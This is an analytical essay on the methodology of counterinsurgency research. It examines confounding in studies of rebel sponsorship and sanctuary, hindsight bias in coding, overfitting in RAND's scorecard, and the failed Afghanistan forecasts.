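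The same thing happens when a group starts losing. UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, had backing from South Africa and several Western governments in its 1975 fight for control of the country. The rival MPLA government pushed it back with the help of Soviet weapons and Cuban troops, and foreign money for UNITA soon stopped. China had earlier moved its support from one Angolan group to another as their fortunes changed. If sponsors abandon rebels who are already losing, the poor record of abandoned insurgents is partly a cause of the abandonment rather than a result of it.

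Sanctuary inside a country is harder still to separate from success. Between March and November 2004, al-Qaeda in Iraq and other insurgents controlled Fallujah, and American troops did not enter the city all summer. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used this haven to become the country's leading insurgent organisation. But the insurgents had the haven only because they had taken control of the city, so treating it as a cause of their strength partly counts that strength twice. The Taliban, by contrast, needed a sanctuary across the border in Pakistan in 2001 because they had just lost.

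A similar problem arises even when sponsors ignore the fighting. Rubin and Malone record whether a group received state support at any point in its history, and groups that survive longer have more years in which to find a sponsor. If every group has a 10 percent chance of gaining a sponsor each year, 10 percent of groups that last one year will have had a sponsor, compared with 65 percent of those that last ten. Support will then be correlated with survival, and with any outcome that survival makes more likely, even if support has no effect.

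A shared cause can produce the correlation without any such sequence. By 1996 the government of Zaire could barely pay its soldiers, and many of them looted instead of fighting. This weakness made it easier for Rwanda and Uganda to send help to Laurent Kabila's rebels, and easier for the rebels to defeat the government. Foreign help, including Rwandan troops, surely mattered. But in a regression that leaves out the state of Zaire's army, damage that Mobutu had done over three decades would be counted as an effect of that help.

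A hostile neighbour may arm the rebels and also force the government to keep its best units on the border. Rubin and Malone find that groups were more likely to have a sponsor when the state they fought was in a militarised dispute with a neighbour, and less likely when neighbouring countries were richer. Both conditions could affect a war apart from any money or guns the rebels receive.

### Predictors scored after the war

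Researchers often have to judge who had support, and they do so after learning who won.

On RAND's scorecard, a government gets credit for reducing the insurgents' tangible support in the decisive phase of the war. But a losing group is short of recruits and money by the end of that phase anyway, partly because people stop joining and funding a losing side. A government that destroys an insurgency will therefore almost always get this credit, which makes the predictor nearly a restatement of the outcome. Judgments about whether an army or an insurgent group was "competent" have the same weakness, since few analysts would call a force competent throughout a war it lost badly.

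Hindsight can badly distort the findings even if it affects only some of the scores. Suppose governments win 50 of 100 wars, and disrupt the rebels' support in half of the wars they win and half of those they lose. The records are clear for 30 of the wins and 30 of the losses. In the other 40 wars, the coder assumes that winning governments disrupted support and losing ones did not. The coder will then record disruption in 35 of the wins and 15 of the losses. Governments recorded as disrupting support will appear to win 70 percent of the time and the others 30 percent, even though disruption made no difference.

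Definitions also leave room for hindsight. Rubin and Malone count a sanctuary as sponsorship only if there is evidence that the host state meant to provide it, while RAND's voluntary category includes hosts that only tolerated the rebels. Connable and Libicki describe the Taliban's haven in Pakistan as effectively voluntary, although Pakistani army units were fighting insurgents there at the time. They describe Syria, which at different times helped, ignored and obstructed foreign fighters on their way to Iraq, as giving at least involuntary sanctuary. Either label is defensible in both cases, so an analyst who knows that the insurgents won may choose the one that gives more weight to the host's help.

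Dated events, such as a border closure, an arms shipment or the arrival of foreign troops, are safer to code. A coder can tell whether they came before or after a turning point in the war, and a second coder can check the date.

### Attempts to isolate the effect

The simplest way to guard against reverse causation is to count only support that arrived before the outcome. Rubin and Malone cite work by the political scientist Belgin San-Akca on 126 foreign-supported groups that fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010. Of these, 81 (64 percent) first received support before their conflict reached 25 deaths. The other 45 first received support later, so it cannot explain why their wars began.

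Measuring support a year before the outcome does not help if the sponsor foresaw that outcome, because a state that expects the rebels to win has good reason to befriend them beforehand. Earlier measurement also does not account for a weak government or a hostile neighbour, which may be present throughout and affect both support and the outcome.

The timing of the control variables also matters. If support makes rebels stronger, a regression that controls for their strength in the middle of the war removes part of the effect it was meant to measure. Researchers should instead control for the group's strength before the support began, but few datasets record it.

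**Models of who gets support.** Another approach is to study sponsors' choices directly. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham 2011) treats sponsorship as a bargain that both sides must accept. Weak groups want help but offer little in return, while strong groups appeal to sponsors but may refuse to take orders. Its results show that moderately strong groups are the most likely to receive support, and that international rivalries and sympathetic populations abroad also make support more likely.

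This complicates the example of strong and weak groups above. If sponsors mostly back groups of middling strength, the unsponsored groups include both those with little hope of winning and some that could win alone. Whether comparing sponsored with unsponsored groups overstates the effect of sponsorship then depends on how many unsponsored groups are of each kind. A linear control for strength would also fit badly, because the chance of support rises with strength and then falls.

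Rubin and Malone test whether sponsorship matters for escalation, which they define as reaching Uppsala's threshold for an armed conflict. They first fit a model with characteristics that predict sponsorship, such as combat experience, a political wing and ethnic ties abroad. They then add sponsorship and see how much better the model predicts conflicts they left out of the fitting.

Rubin and Malone measure how well a model predicts escalation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that escalated than to one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model that uses only sponsorship scores 0.72. A model that uses the groups' other characteristics scores 0.897, and adding sponsorship raises this to 0.921. Rubin and Malone conclude that sponsorship adds little, and that the qualities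 that attract sponsors probably also explain why groups escalate.

Rubin and Malone's evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They also compare how well the models fit the original data, using the deviance, a measure of misfit. Adding sponsorship lowers the deviance from 782 to 692, a drop of 90.6 before rounding. If sponsorship carried no extra information, a drop of more than 3.84 would happen only about 5 percent of the time. Rubin and Malone nevertheless write that the model with sponsorship is not significantly better, which does not follow from the figures in their table.

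The small rise in AUC is also a poor test of causation. If sponsors backed every strong group and no weak one, sponsorship would add nothing to a prediction that already used strength, even if no group could fight without foreign money. The difference between 0.897 and 0.921 is also uncertain, because the test set had only 192 conflicts, of which perhaps 40 escalated. The result does show that sponsored groups differ from other groups in ways that matter for escalation. It doesn't show how much of that difference is due to the sponsors, and it concerns escalation rather than victory.

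**Matching.** Researchers can pair each sponsored group with an unsponsored one that looks similar. This avoids comparing well-organised rebels with a handful of students, and it shows which groups have no counterpart. But matching balances only what the dataset records. Intelligence services choose clients using secret reports and personal contacts, so two groups that look alike in the data may have looked very different to the sponsor. The earlier example, where a measure that is right for 80 percent of groups leaves 18 of the 24 points in place, applies to matching as well as regression.

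An instrument is a factor that changes a group's chance of getting support but affects the outcome in no other way. Ethnic ties are a possible instrument, since Rubin and Malone find that groups with ethnic kin in a neighbouring state or major power are more likely to have a sponsor. Suppose 60 percent of groups with such kin have a sponsor and 34 percent win, while 30 percent of groups without kin have a sponsor and 25 percent win. Having kin then raises the sponsorship rate by 30 percentage points and the victory rate by 9. If kin affect victory only through sponsorship, dividing 9 by 30 gives an estimate that having a sponsor raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points.

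The weak assumption is that kin abroad affect the outcome only through state support. They also send money and hide fighters themselves. The Tamil Tigers, for instance, had a safe haven among Tamils in India and money from Tamils elsewhere. If private help of this kind accounts for 6 of the 9 points, the estimated effect of state support falls from 30 points to 10, because the calculation divides by a small number, which magnifies any flaw in the instrument.

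The most convincing evidence that sanctuary and sponsorship matter comes from cases in which a sponsor left for reasons unrelated to how the rebels were doing. In July 1949 Yugoslavia closed its border to the Greek communist insurgents, who had sided with Stalin in his split with the Yugoslav leader Tito. The insurgents lost their main sanctuary and most of their supplies, and the war ended within months.

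Even in Greece, other things had changed before Yugoslavia closed its border. The insurgents had switched to conventional tactics in late 1947, which suited the much larger Greek army. The army had grown from about 90,000 troops in 1946 to nearly 200,000, while the insurgents had perhaps 20,000. It also had a new commander and was already winning by the spring of 1949. Connable and Libicki call the Yugoslav sanctuary indispensable, but they list it alongside the army's recovery and the insurgents' change of tactics. The closure probably hastened the insurgents' defeat, but it is harder to say whether it caused it.

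The end of the Cold War offers the same kind of test on a larger scale, because Washington and Moscow cut aid in many wars at once. A researcher could compare how success rates changed for rebels who had depended on a superpower and for rebels who had not. If the first group's rate fell from 40 to 20 percent and the second's from 25 to 20, the estimated effect of losing a patron would be a drop of 15 percentage points.

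But in many wars the two superpowers had backed opposite sides, so the shock took support away from governments as well as rebels. *Competitive Intervention, Protracted Conflict, and the Global Prevalence of Civil War* (Anderson 2019) studies civil wars between 1975 and 2009, along with the war in Angola, and attributes the recent decline in the number and length of civil wars to changes in such two-sided intervention. This is evidence that rival sponsors prolong wars, but it does not show how much a sponsor improves its own side's chance of winning. Support for a rebel group may bring in a sponsor for the government and leave the balance unchanged.

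**Sensitivity analysis.** When no design removes the bias, researchers can ask how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. Epidemiologists use a figure called the E-value for this:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the ratio of the two success rates. In the 89-case table, insurgents with a voluntary sanctuary won 63 percent of the wars that had a winner, and those without a sanctuary won 19 percent. RR is therefore 3.3, which gives an E-value of 6.1. To explain away the whole difference, a hidden factor would need to be about six times as common among insurgents with a sanctuary and make victory about six times as likely. If either of these associations were weaker, the other would need to be stronger.

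Few single characteristics of a rebel group are that powerful, so the sanctuary finding is hard to dismiss. But allowing for sampling error, the 95 percent interval for the ratio goes down to about 1.2, and a hidden factor with links of only 1.6 could move that lower limit to 1. The E-value also assumes that the coding is right.

### Causal claims that remain plausible

The best-supported claim is that foreign aid makes rebel forces more capable. A University of Maryland dissertation, *The Provision and Impact of External Military Support to Combatants in Civil War*, finds that support strongly affects whether rebels can build large forces protected from state attacks, although the effect depends on the kind of support. Capability is a better measure of aid's effect than victory is, because it comes sooner after the aid and has fewer other causes.

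China supplied the Vietnamese communists with about 560 tanks and well over 60,000 artillery pieces and mortars between 1964 and 1975, and the Soviet Union sent more. South Vietnam's American aid shrank after 1973. By late 1974 a fifth of its air force could not fly for lack of fuel and parts, and its infantrymen had a ration of 85 rounds a day. Foreign aid clearly affected how well each side could fight, but it is much less certain that equal aid would have saved the South Vietnamese government, which had other weaknesses.

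Sudden changes in foreign support plausibly also help to end wars. In *Civil War Termination* (2013), Fearon and Laitin drew 30 cases at random and traced how each war ended. They found fairly strong support for the idea that changes in foreign intervention commonly end civil wars by shifting the military balance. Changes of leadership could have the same effect. Random selection guards against choosing only the wars that fit the theory, but working back from an ending does not show how often sponsors came or went without the war ending.

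The kind of support probably matters more than a score from 0 to 2 can capture. *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed, 2017) argues that a government may be unsure how much outside help strengthens the rebels, which makes it harder to agree on terms. Money creates the most doubt, because rebels can spend it on anything. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *External Support and Civil War Termination*, wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received money as when they received other support, and wars were shorter when foreign troops fought on the rebels' side. Selection could explain part of this too, because donors may send money to rebels in wars they expect to last, and states may commit troops when they think a single offensive will end the war.

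Training gives a slightly cleaner comparison. *Teaching from experience* (2020), a study of conflicts from 1975 to 2010, found that rebels whose trainers had once been successful rebels did better than both rebels with no training and those whose trainers had no experience of civil war. Both trained groups had found a willing sponsor, so the difference between them cannot come simply from having attracted one. It could still arise because former rebels are better at spotting promising recruits.

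Sanctuary plausibly matters most to insurgents who have nowhere else to train, rest and store weapons. The Greek communists depended on Yugoslavia for supplies. In Iraq's Anbar province, insurgents had weapons from old army stores and many were former soldiers, so a garage or a farmhouse met most of their needs. Connable and Libicki therefore doubt that losing the Syrian haven would have ended the Anbar insurgency. They link its defeat more closely to the loss of havens inside Iraq, which disappeared just as more American troops arrived and local tribes turned against al-Qaeda.

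The Taliban needed Pakistan more. After their defeat in 2001 they recovered across the border, and by 2006 they had taken several districts in southern Afghanistan. They probably could not have done so without a place to regroup. They captured Kabul in August 2021, as American forces were completing their withdrawal. They had had the sanctuary for almost twenty years, so it helps explain why they were still fighting in 2021, but not why they won that year.

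## What thirty or seventy cases can establish

In 2010, RAND reported in *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* that a simple score correctly separated the wins from the losses in all 30 wars it studied. Governments whose good practices clearly outnumbered their bad ones won, and the rest lost, "without exception". RAND advised commanders to keep such a score during a war and to change strategy if the balance was wrong. The value of that advice depends on how well a rule that fits 30 finished wars predicts the outcome of a new one.

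### How RAND built the scorecard

The analysts began with 20 approaches to counterinsurgency from the military literature, such as deploying large numbers of troops or investing in local development. They turned these into 57 yes-or-no factors and added 19 others, including air superiority and the presence of valuable crops or minerals. They dropped other factors that they could not establish from the historical record or that proved to have "no analytical value".

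Most approaches had several factors, and the analysts used the outcomes to decide how many a government needed before they credited it with the approach. Strategic communication, which covers a government's messages and whether its conduct matches them, has seven factors. At a threshold of two, all eight winning governments qualify, along with only two of the 22 losing ones. At a threshold of four, only four governments would have qualified, all of them winners. RAND chose two because it separated wins from losses best.

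The analysts compiled 15 good practices and 12 bad ones from this bank of 76 factors. Some are single factors, such as whether the state was competent, while others are whole approaches with their thresholds. An item qualified if earlier research gave strong reason to include it or if it was strongly related to the outcome in the 30 wars. Each good practice adds a point and each bad one subtracts one.

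| War | Result for the government | Score | Good practices | Bad practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | win | +13 | 14 | 1 |
| Turkey (PKK), 1984–1999 | win | +6 | 11 | 5 |
| Croatia, 1992–1995 | win | +5 | 8 | 3 |
| Nicaragua (Contras), 1981–1990 | loss | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nepal, 1997–2006 | loss | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| Afghanistan, 1992–1996 | loss | −10 | 0 | 10 |

In the 2010 study, all 22 losses score 0 or less, and all eight wins score at least +5. RAND says its 2013 reports supersede that study in most respects. The newer version uses 15 good practices and 11 bad ones, and it also sorts all of its 59 wars correctly. Its lowest winning score is +2.

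The points are a rough measure. The scorecard counts providing basic services twice, once as a good practice and once as one of five signs of a legitimate government. RAND does not believe the practices matter equally, and presents the sum as a striking way to show that winners and losers behaved differently.

### What a perfect fit is worth

A rule is overfitted if it reflects chance features of the cases it was drawn from, so that it does worse on new ones. Overfitting is more likely the more choices researchers can make after seeing the results.

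In 1965 the American information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how easily a weighted sum can separate cases into two groups. Suppose there are *N* wars and *k* factors, and a researcher may give each factor any weight and put the dividing line anywhere. The number of different ways of labelling the wars as wins and losses that some choice of weights can reproduce is:

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *k*)]

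Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. With 30 wars and 27 factors, the formula gives all but 60 of the 1,073,741,824 possible labellings. A researcher who assigned wins and losses by tossing coins would almost certainly find weights that fit them perfectly.

Cover's result assumes that the cases are in general position, which means that no unusual number of them lie on the same plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions). Yes-or-no factors often violate this assumption. If two wars have the same answers to every question but different outcomes, no weights can separate them. The figure is therefore idealised, but it shows that a perfect fit means little when the weights are free. The larger study, with 59 wars and 26 factors, is harder to fit by accident, because only about a quarter of all labellings could be separated.

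RAND weights every item equally, which removes this freedom: once the items are fixed, the scores put the wars in a single order. If that order were unrelated to who won, the chance of the eight wins taking the top eight places would be one in 5,852,925. This result would have been a remarkable discovery if the scorecard had been written before anyone looked at the 30 wars.

But choosing the items after seeing the wars restores some of the freedom. Suppose all 76 factors were coin tosses, unrelated to who won. By chance, some would still be more common among the eight wins and others among the 22 losses. A researcher could keep the 27 with the largest differences, calling the first kind good and the second kind bad. Those differences would average about 30 percentage points, so the wins would score about eight points higher than the losses (27 × 0.30). Within each group, the scores would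 have a standard deviation of only about 2.5. The two groups would barely overlap, and sometimes not at all, even though the score could not predict the outcome of a new war.

In RAND's actual table, wins average +9.3 and losses −5.3, a gap of 14.6 points. That is nearly twice the gap this process would produce from noise, and RAND picked many of its items on theoretical grounds, so selecting items that happened to fit is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

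A bigger problem is that the items can partly measure victory itself. One of the 27 items is enough to separate the wins from the losses in all 30 wars. Every winning government had achieved at least three of ten reductions in the insurgents' tangible support, and no losing government had achieved more than two. Analysts scored this item after the war, so, as with other predictors scored that way, a good score partly describes the victory it is supposed to predict.

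RAND anticipated the objection that it is a tautology to say a government wins by doing everything winners do, and replied "so be it", because it proved true in every case. This is a fair defence of the scorecard as a description, but a commander needs to know which of the things winners do a government can do before it is winning.

The study also acknowledges that no second analyst rescored the wars, because the cost was too high, and that some of the scores are probably wrong. Its claim that small errors would not change the main finding is correct for random mistakes, which would have to total five points to bring the Contra war level with Croatia. Hindsight is a more serious problem, because knowing who won pushes the scores for wins and losses further apart.

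### Looking for the practices that matter

Even if the score is sound, it does not show which practices win wars. To find out, RAND used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for sets of cases too large to compare by hand and too small for most statistics.

QCA turns each war into a row of yes-or-no answers and groups the wars with identical rows. It then removes conditions that make no difference. If governments with good intelligence always won, whether or not their borders were secure, QCA removes border security and keeps intelligence. The aim is to find the shortest combinations of conditions that account for every outcome.

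RAND analyzed together 12 approaches that had done well when tested individually. Twelve yes-or-no conditions allow 4,096 combinations, but only 18 occurred in the 30 wars. In ten of the wars, the government applied none of the 12 approaches and lost. The analysis produced 16 explanations that each fit all 30 wars. One is that governments win if they reduce the insurgents' tangible support. Another is that they win if they communicate well and less support reaches the insurgents from across the border.

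The data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because winning governments did most things well and losing ones did most things badly. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) put this first among their conclusions in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, writing that effective practices "tend to run in packs". The 27 items therefore amount to far fewer than 27 independent pieces of evidence. A capable state with a loyal population might score well on most of them whatever doctrine its army followed.

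A reviewer suggested that low thresholds had made the winners look too similar. When RAND raised the thresholds, fewer explanations remained, and most of them included good intelligence. But this result depended mainly on two wars, in Algeria and Burundi, and RAND warns readers not to make too much of it.

QCA can also find patterns in noise. Bear Braumoeller points out in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2015) that the method compares many combinations at once and has no built-in way to estimate how many would fit by chance. Twelve approaches, each present or absent, give 264 possible pairs of conditions. Suppose each pair occurs in three of the 30 wars, and eight wins are assigned to the wars at random. The chance that all three of a pair's wars are wins is (8/30) × (7/29) × (6/28), or 1.4 percent, so we would expect three or four of the 264 pairs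 to occur only in wins.

Braumoeller's remedy is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the wins and losses among the cases many times, repeats the analysis each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one. In a published study of protest movements in the Arab Spring, even very strong QCA results turned out to be plausibly the product of chance.

The dispute over repression shows why it matters which practices determine the outcome. RAND concludes that repression wins phases of a war but usually not the whole war. In its data, 18 of the 22 losing governments used both escalating repression and collective punishment in the decisive phase, compared with two of the eight winners (Turkey and Croatia). In 14 of the 22 lost wars, repression had earlier given the government the upper hand for a time.

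Joshua Rovner and Tim Hoyt of the US Naval War College objected in *Foreign Policy*. Small Wars Journal's *There's no checklist for counterinsurgency* (2010) reports their argument that building a state usually involves a ruthless contest for power, and that ending that contest usually requires some "bad practices". In their view, outsiders who interrupt it to follow good doctrine may only prolong the war. One of their counterexamples was Sri Lanka, whose government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

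Small Wars Journal's *Counterinsurgency study is much more than a checklist* (2010) quotes Paul's reply that the study "isn't perfect; little in social science is". He complained that the critics had exploited the study's openness about its limits while overlooking its strengths. John Fishel, who had co-written an earlier statistical study of counterinsurgency, also defended RAND in a Small Wars Journal comment. That earlier study had five exceptions among 43 cases, and he thought exceptions called for further research rather than abandoning the method.

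Fishel's defence works better for a study that admits exceptions than for one that reports none. But Sri Lanka contradicts the scorecard only if its government's bad practices matched or outnumbered its good ones. Turkey scored +6 even with five bad practices, the most of any winner. Rovner and Hoyt's objection is stronger against the advice to avoid repression, because the data cannot show whether repression caused governments to lose or losing governments became more repressive.

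### How much chance remains

RAND computed no significance tests, on the grounds that its 30 wars were the full set for the period and not a sample. This is reasonable for describing those wars, of which governments won 8, or 27 percent. For forecasting other wars, however, the 30 are a small sample of how such conflicts can turn out, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the government win rate runs from about 14 to 44 percent.

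In the larger study, governments won 28 of 59 wars, or 47 percent, with an interval of 35 to 60 percent. Doubling the number of wars narrowed the interval only from 30 points to 25, because halving its width takes about four times as many cases.

The new rate also lies outside the first interval. If RAND kept its verdicts on the original 30 wars, governments won 20 of the 29 it added, or 69 percent. Most of the added wars were older than the original ones, and confidence intervals account for chance but not for a change in the kind of war being counted.

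These intervals also treat the wars as independent. Eight of the original 30 followed the break-up of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, and governments lost seven of them. If cases come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of wars in the same group, the number of independent cases they are worth is roughly:

effective *N* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If thirty wars fall into groups of three, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as 15 independent wars. The interval for a success rate of 27 percent would then run from about 11 to 52 percent.

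A perfect record in a small sample is also compatible with a substantial failure rate. Eight governments scored +5 or more, and all eight won. Even if RAND had fixed the rule in advance, a true failure rate as high as 31 percent would produce eight straight wins about once in twenty tries (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). In the larger study, all 28 governments with positive scores won, which would happen about as often with a failure rate of 10 percent. There is even less evidence for development aid. RAND found "strong support" for this approach because both of its factors were present in four wins and no losses. A practice that succeeds only 47 percent of the time would win four out of four about once in twenty tries.

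Studies with small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin explain why in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). Suppose a practice raises a government's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and a researcher compares 15 wars in which governments used it with 15 in which they did not. The standard error of the difference is about 18 points, so a difference must be at least 36 points to be statistically significant. Most such studies will find no significant effect. Those that do will put it at about 44 points on average, more than four times its true size, and about 7 percent of them will get the direction wrong.

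If researchers publish mainly their significant findings, large effects will be overrepresented in the literature, so a huge difference in a table of 30 wars is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller.

### Three forecasts for Afghanistan

The best check on a rule is an out-of-sample test, which applies the rule to cases that weren't used to make it. RAND could have run one when it expanded the study, by applying the 2010 scorecard unchanged to the added wars and publishing the number of errors. Instead, it published a revised scorecard for the whole set.

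A common substitute is to remove one war at a time, derive the rule from the others and check whether it classifies the missing war correctly. RAND's scorecard passes easily if we recalculate only the dividing line. Without Croatia, the lowest winning score is +6 and the highest losing score is 0, so a line halfway between them at +3 puts Croatia (+5) among the winners. But RAND had already used Croatia, along with the other wars, to choose the scorecard's items and set their thresholds. A fair test would also repeat those choices each time a war is removed.

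The war in Afghanistan was closer to a real test because RAND scored it three times while it was still going on. In early 2011, RAND asked a panel of 11 people with knowledge of the war to answer the scorecard's 51 detailed questions. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, read one another's anonymous reasons, then revise their answers. A good practice counted only if it was present across most of the area of conflict, while a bad one counted if it was more than an isolated incident. A factor received half a point if fewer than 70 percent of the panel agreed on it.

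| Date of scoring | Good practices | Bad practices | Score | Position among past wars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2011 | 8 | 4.5 | +3.5 | between the highest loss (0) and the lowest win (+5) |
| Early 2013 | 8 | 6 | +2 | level with the lowest wins |
| 2015 | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2 | level with the lowest wins |

The second score is lower than the first, but *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues 2013) reports an overall improvement, because Afghanistan had moved from the gap into the group of winners. At least part of that move came from the larger set of wars, which had lowered the minimum score for that group from +5 to +2. The report also warns that Afghanistan had more bad practices than any past winner. The third scoring, summarised in *COIN Scorecard Update* (Paul and Clarke 2016), again placed Afghanistan among the historical winners, but the government fell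 in August 2021.

RAND had not promised a victory in Afghanistan. In 2011, it cautioned that its model had sorted 30 past wars perfectly but might not do the same for others, and that adding cases would probably change the model slightly. The 2013 panel doubted that the Afghan government could keep up several of the good practices after foreign troops left. By 2015, Paul and Clarke thought a negotiated settlement was the most promising end, with Afghan forces holding a stalemate until then.

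Some individual items suggested a worse outcome than the total score did. In 2011 the panel credited the government's side with only one of the ten reductions in tangible support, when every winner among the 30 wars had at least three. In 2015, Paul and Clarke reported that disruption of the insurgents' support and motivated government forces, both essential to past successes, were still missing. Anyone who had relied on tangible support alone would have expected a defeat. That rule and the full scorecard fit the original 30 wars equally well but led to different predictions for Afghanistan.

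The main defence of the scorecard is that the American withdrawal changed the conditions the panels had scored. The Afghan government lost foreign air support, advisers and maintenance crews in 2021, and a panel that summer would surely have given it a lower score. RAND also designed the scorecard for the decisive phase of a war, and the war in Afghanistan was not in that phase in 2015.

This defence is reasonable, but it ties the scorecard to a phase that forecasters cannot identify in advance. In RAND's own data, earlier phases seem to be poor predictors of who wins. Governments had the upper hand at the end of 26 intermediate phases and eventually won the war after seven of them (27 percent). They were behind at the end of 30 others and eventually won after nine (30 percent). The withdrawal was also foreseeable in 2013, because the coalition was already preparing to hand over responsibility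 for security the following year.

A single failure is weak evidence about how often the rule fails, because a rule that is wrong only once in 40 applications could be wrong the first time. But Afghanistan shows that a positive score part-way through a war does not ensure victory.

The same gap between explaining the past and forecasting also appears in other conflict research. *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke, 2010) re-examined two influential models of why civil wars begin, including Fearon and Laitin's. Several statistically significant predictors added little or nothing to forecast accuracy. With a probability cut-off of 50 percent, Fearon and Laitin's model predicted none of the outbreaks in its own data.

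A predictor can be statistically significant and still forecast poorly when the event is rare. Suppose a war begins in 2 percent of country-years with mountainous terrain and 1 percent of those without. With 5,000 country-years of each kind, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a forecaster who predicted a war in every mountainous country-year would be wrong 98 percent of the time. This problem is less severe for insurgency forecasts because victory and defeat are both common outcomes, but researchers still need to test a predictor's forecasting accuracy separately from its significance.

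### The five-factors model

A project at the US Army War College arrived at a very different rule with an even bolder claim. According to the Strategic Studies Institute's *SOIC Study Methodology*, the Study of Internal Conflict began in 2014 under Chris Mason and now covers 53 conflicts since 1945. Researchers screened more than 40 social, economic, political and geographical variables and kept those that correlated with government failure in at least 90 percent of cases. Five passed:

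- less than 85 percent of the population identifies mainly with the nation
- less than 85 percent regards the government as legitimate
- less than 85 percent is sealed off from meaningful contact with the rebels
- the rebels have a lasting sanctuary across a border
- the government had no sustainable security force when the war began.

The Strategic Studies Institute reports that governments facing any one of these lost at least 94 percent of the time, and that they lost every time when the insurgents had sanctuary or there was no security force. Connable and Libicki, however, counted 12 government victories over insurgents who had a voluntary sanctuary.

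Part of the difference comes from coding. If rebels had a sanctuary at the start but the government later sealed the border, the study records no sanctuary. Suppose 20 wars begin with a rebel sanctuary, and governments win the eight in which they seal the border and lose the other 12. The study will then show governments losing all 12 wars with a sanctuary, although they won 40 percent of the wars that began with one. The 40 percent figure is the relevant one at the start of a war, when nobody knows whether the government will seal the border.

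The study also describes its 90 percent threshold in two different ways. In one place it is the share of failed governments that had the factor, and in another it is how reliably the factor's presence predicts failure. These can differ widely. If 28 of 30 failed governments had a factor, but so did 14 of 23 that survived, the factor was present in 93 percent of failures, but the government failed in only 67 percent of the wars where the factor appeared (28 of 42).

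When several factors are present, the researchers estimate the government's chance of survival by multiplying the chances associated with each factor. Two factors that each leave a 6 percent chance would together leave a 0.36 percent chance. Multiplying is valid only if the factors work independently, and the Strategic Studies Institute itself notes that weak national identity and low legitimacy often go together. If they are two signs of the same weakness, the chance stays close to 6 percent.

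The choice of cases also raises doubt. The project has completed more than 60 case studies, but according to a footnote, researchers later found that some of the early ones covered conflicts that did not meet the entry criteria. Removing such cases is proper if the people applying the criteria ignore the outcome, but ignoring it is hard once the case study is finished. A few removals could change the findings. If a factor was fatal in 29 of 30 wars, restoring five wars in which the factor was present and the government survived would lower its record from 97 to 83 percent, below the threshold for inclusion. RAND's larger study, which excluded 12 cases, is open to the same doubt.

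The two models have nearly opposite implications for governments. RAND concludes that governments can recover from a bad start by changing their practices, since three of the eight winners had the upper hand only in the decisive phase. The Strategic Studies Institute concludes that outcomes depend mostly on conditions that exist before the fighting starts, and that only two of the five factors can change meaningfully afterwards. It found no evidence that development projects and similar measures had increased popular support for a government anywhere.

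Both rules fit their own cases almost perfectly, so how well they fit cannot show which is right. A better test would use wars for which the rules predict different outcomes, such as one where the rebels have a lasting sanctuary but the government follows most of RAND's good practices. Researchers would have to score each war before it ended and not change the score afterwards.

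## Which findings survive a change of dataset

Researchers can also test a finding by checking whether it holds in a dataset of wars that someone else chose and coded. This is a weaker test than forecasting because the outcomes are already known, but researchers can do it without waiting for a war to end.

Datasets code the same conflicts differently enough that it is worth testing a finding on more than one. In *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) compared how five sources coded the outcomes of 36 conflicts. The sources were their own Institute for Defense Analyses, the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, RAND, and Lyall and Wilson. At least four of the five had coded each conflict. They agreed completely on 11 conflicts, all but one agreed on another 12, and they were divided on the remaining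 13. For example, Lyall and Wilson code Cyprus, El Salvador and Guatemala as draws, while Kneece and colleagues code all three as government wins.

### The long decline in government victories

Two datasets show the same long decline in how often the stronger side wins. In Lyall and Wilson's data, the success rate of great powers fell from 81 to 40 percent after the First World War. In Arreguín-Toft's data, the success rate of strong actors fell from 88 to 49 percent between the early nineteenth century and the late twentieth.

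The two results are not fully independent, because both studies drew on the Correlates of War list. But their rules for including conflicts are very different, so neither rule is likely to have produced the decline by itself. The definition of success matters more, because Zhukov found a steady fall only under his lenient definition. Lasting pacification was rare in every period, so the decline was in governments' ability to disrupt insurgents, which is a narrower finding than one would infer from the headline figures.

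Researchers agree less about the cause. Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies took much of their food and fodder from the countryside, so soldiers had to deal with villagers and learned who the rebels were. A motorised army brings its own supplies and patrols in vehicles, so it has more trouble telling rebels from civilians. The timing fits, since armies motorised after the First World War. However, the success rate fell slightly more for other states than for the great powers, although most of the other states had fewer vehicles. Either a few vehicles are enough to cause most of the decline, or something else changed for all these states.

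Arreguín-Toft attributes the fall in strong actors' win rate to weak actors' growing use of strategies that their opponents were badly placed to counter. In his data, strong actors won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach and 37 percent of the others. At those rates, no mixture of the two kinds of war would produce the 88 percent win rate of the early period, and only a complete switch from the first kind to the second would lower the rate by 39 points, the size of the actual fall. Chance may account for some of the early figure, which is based on 34 wars, but strategy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

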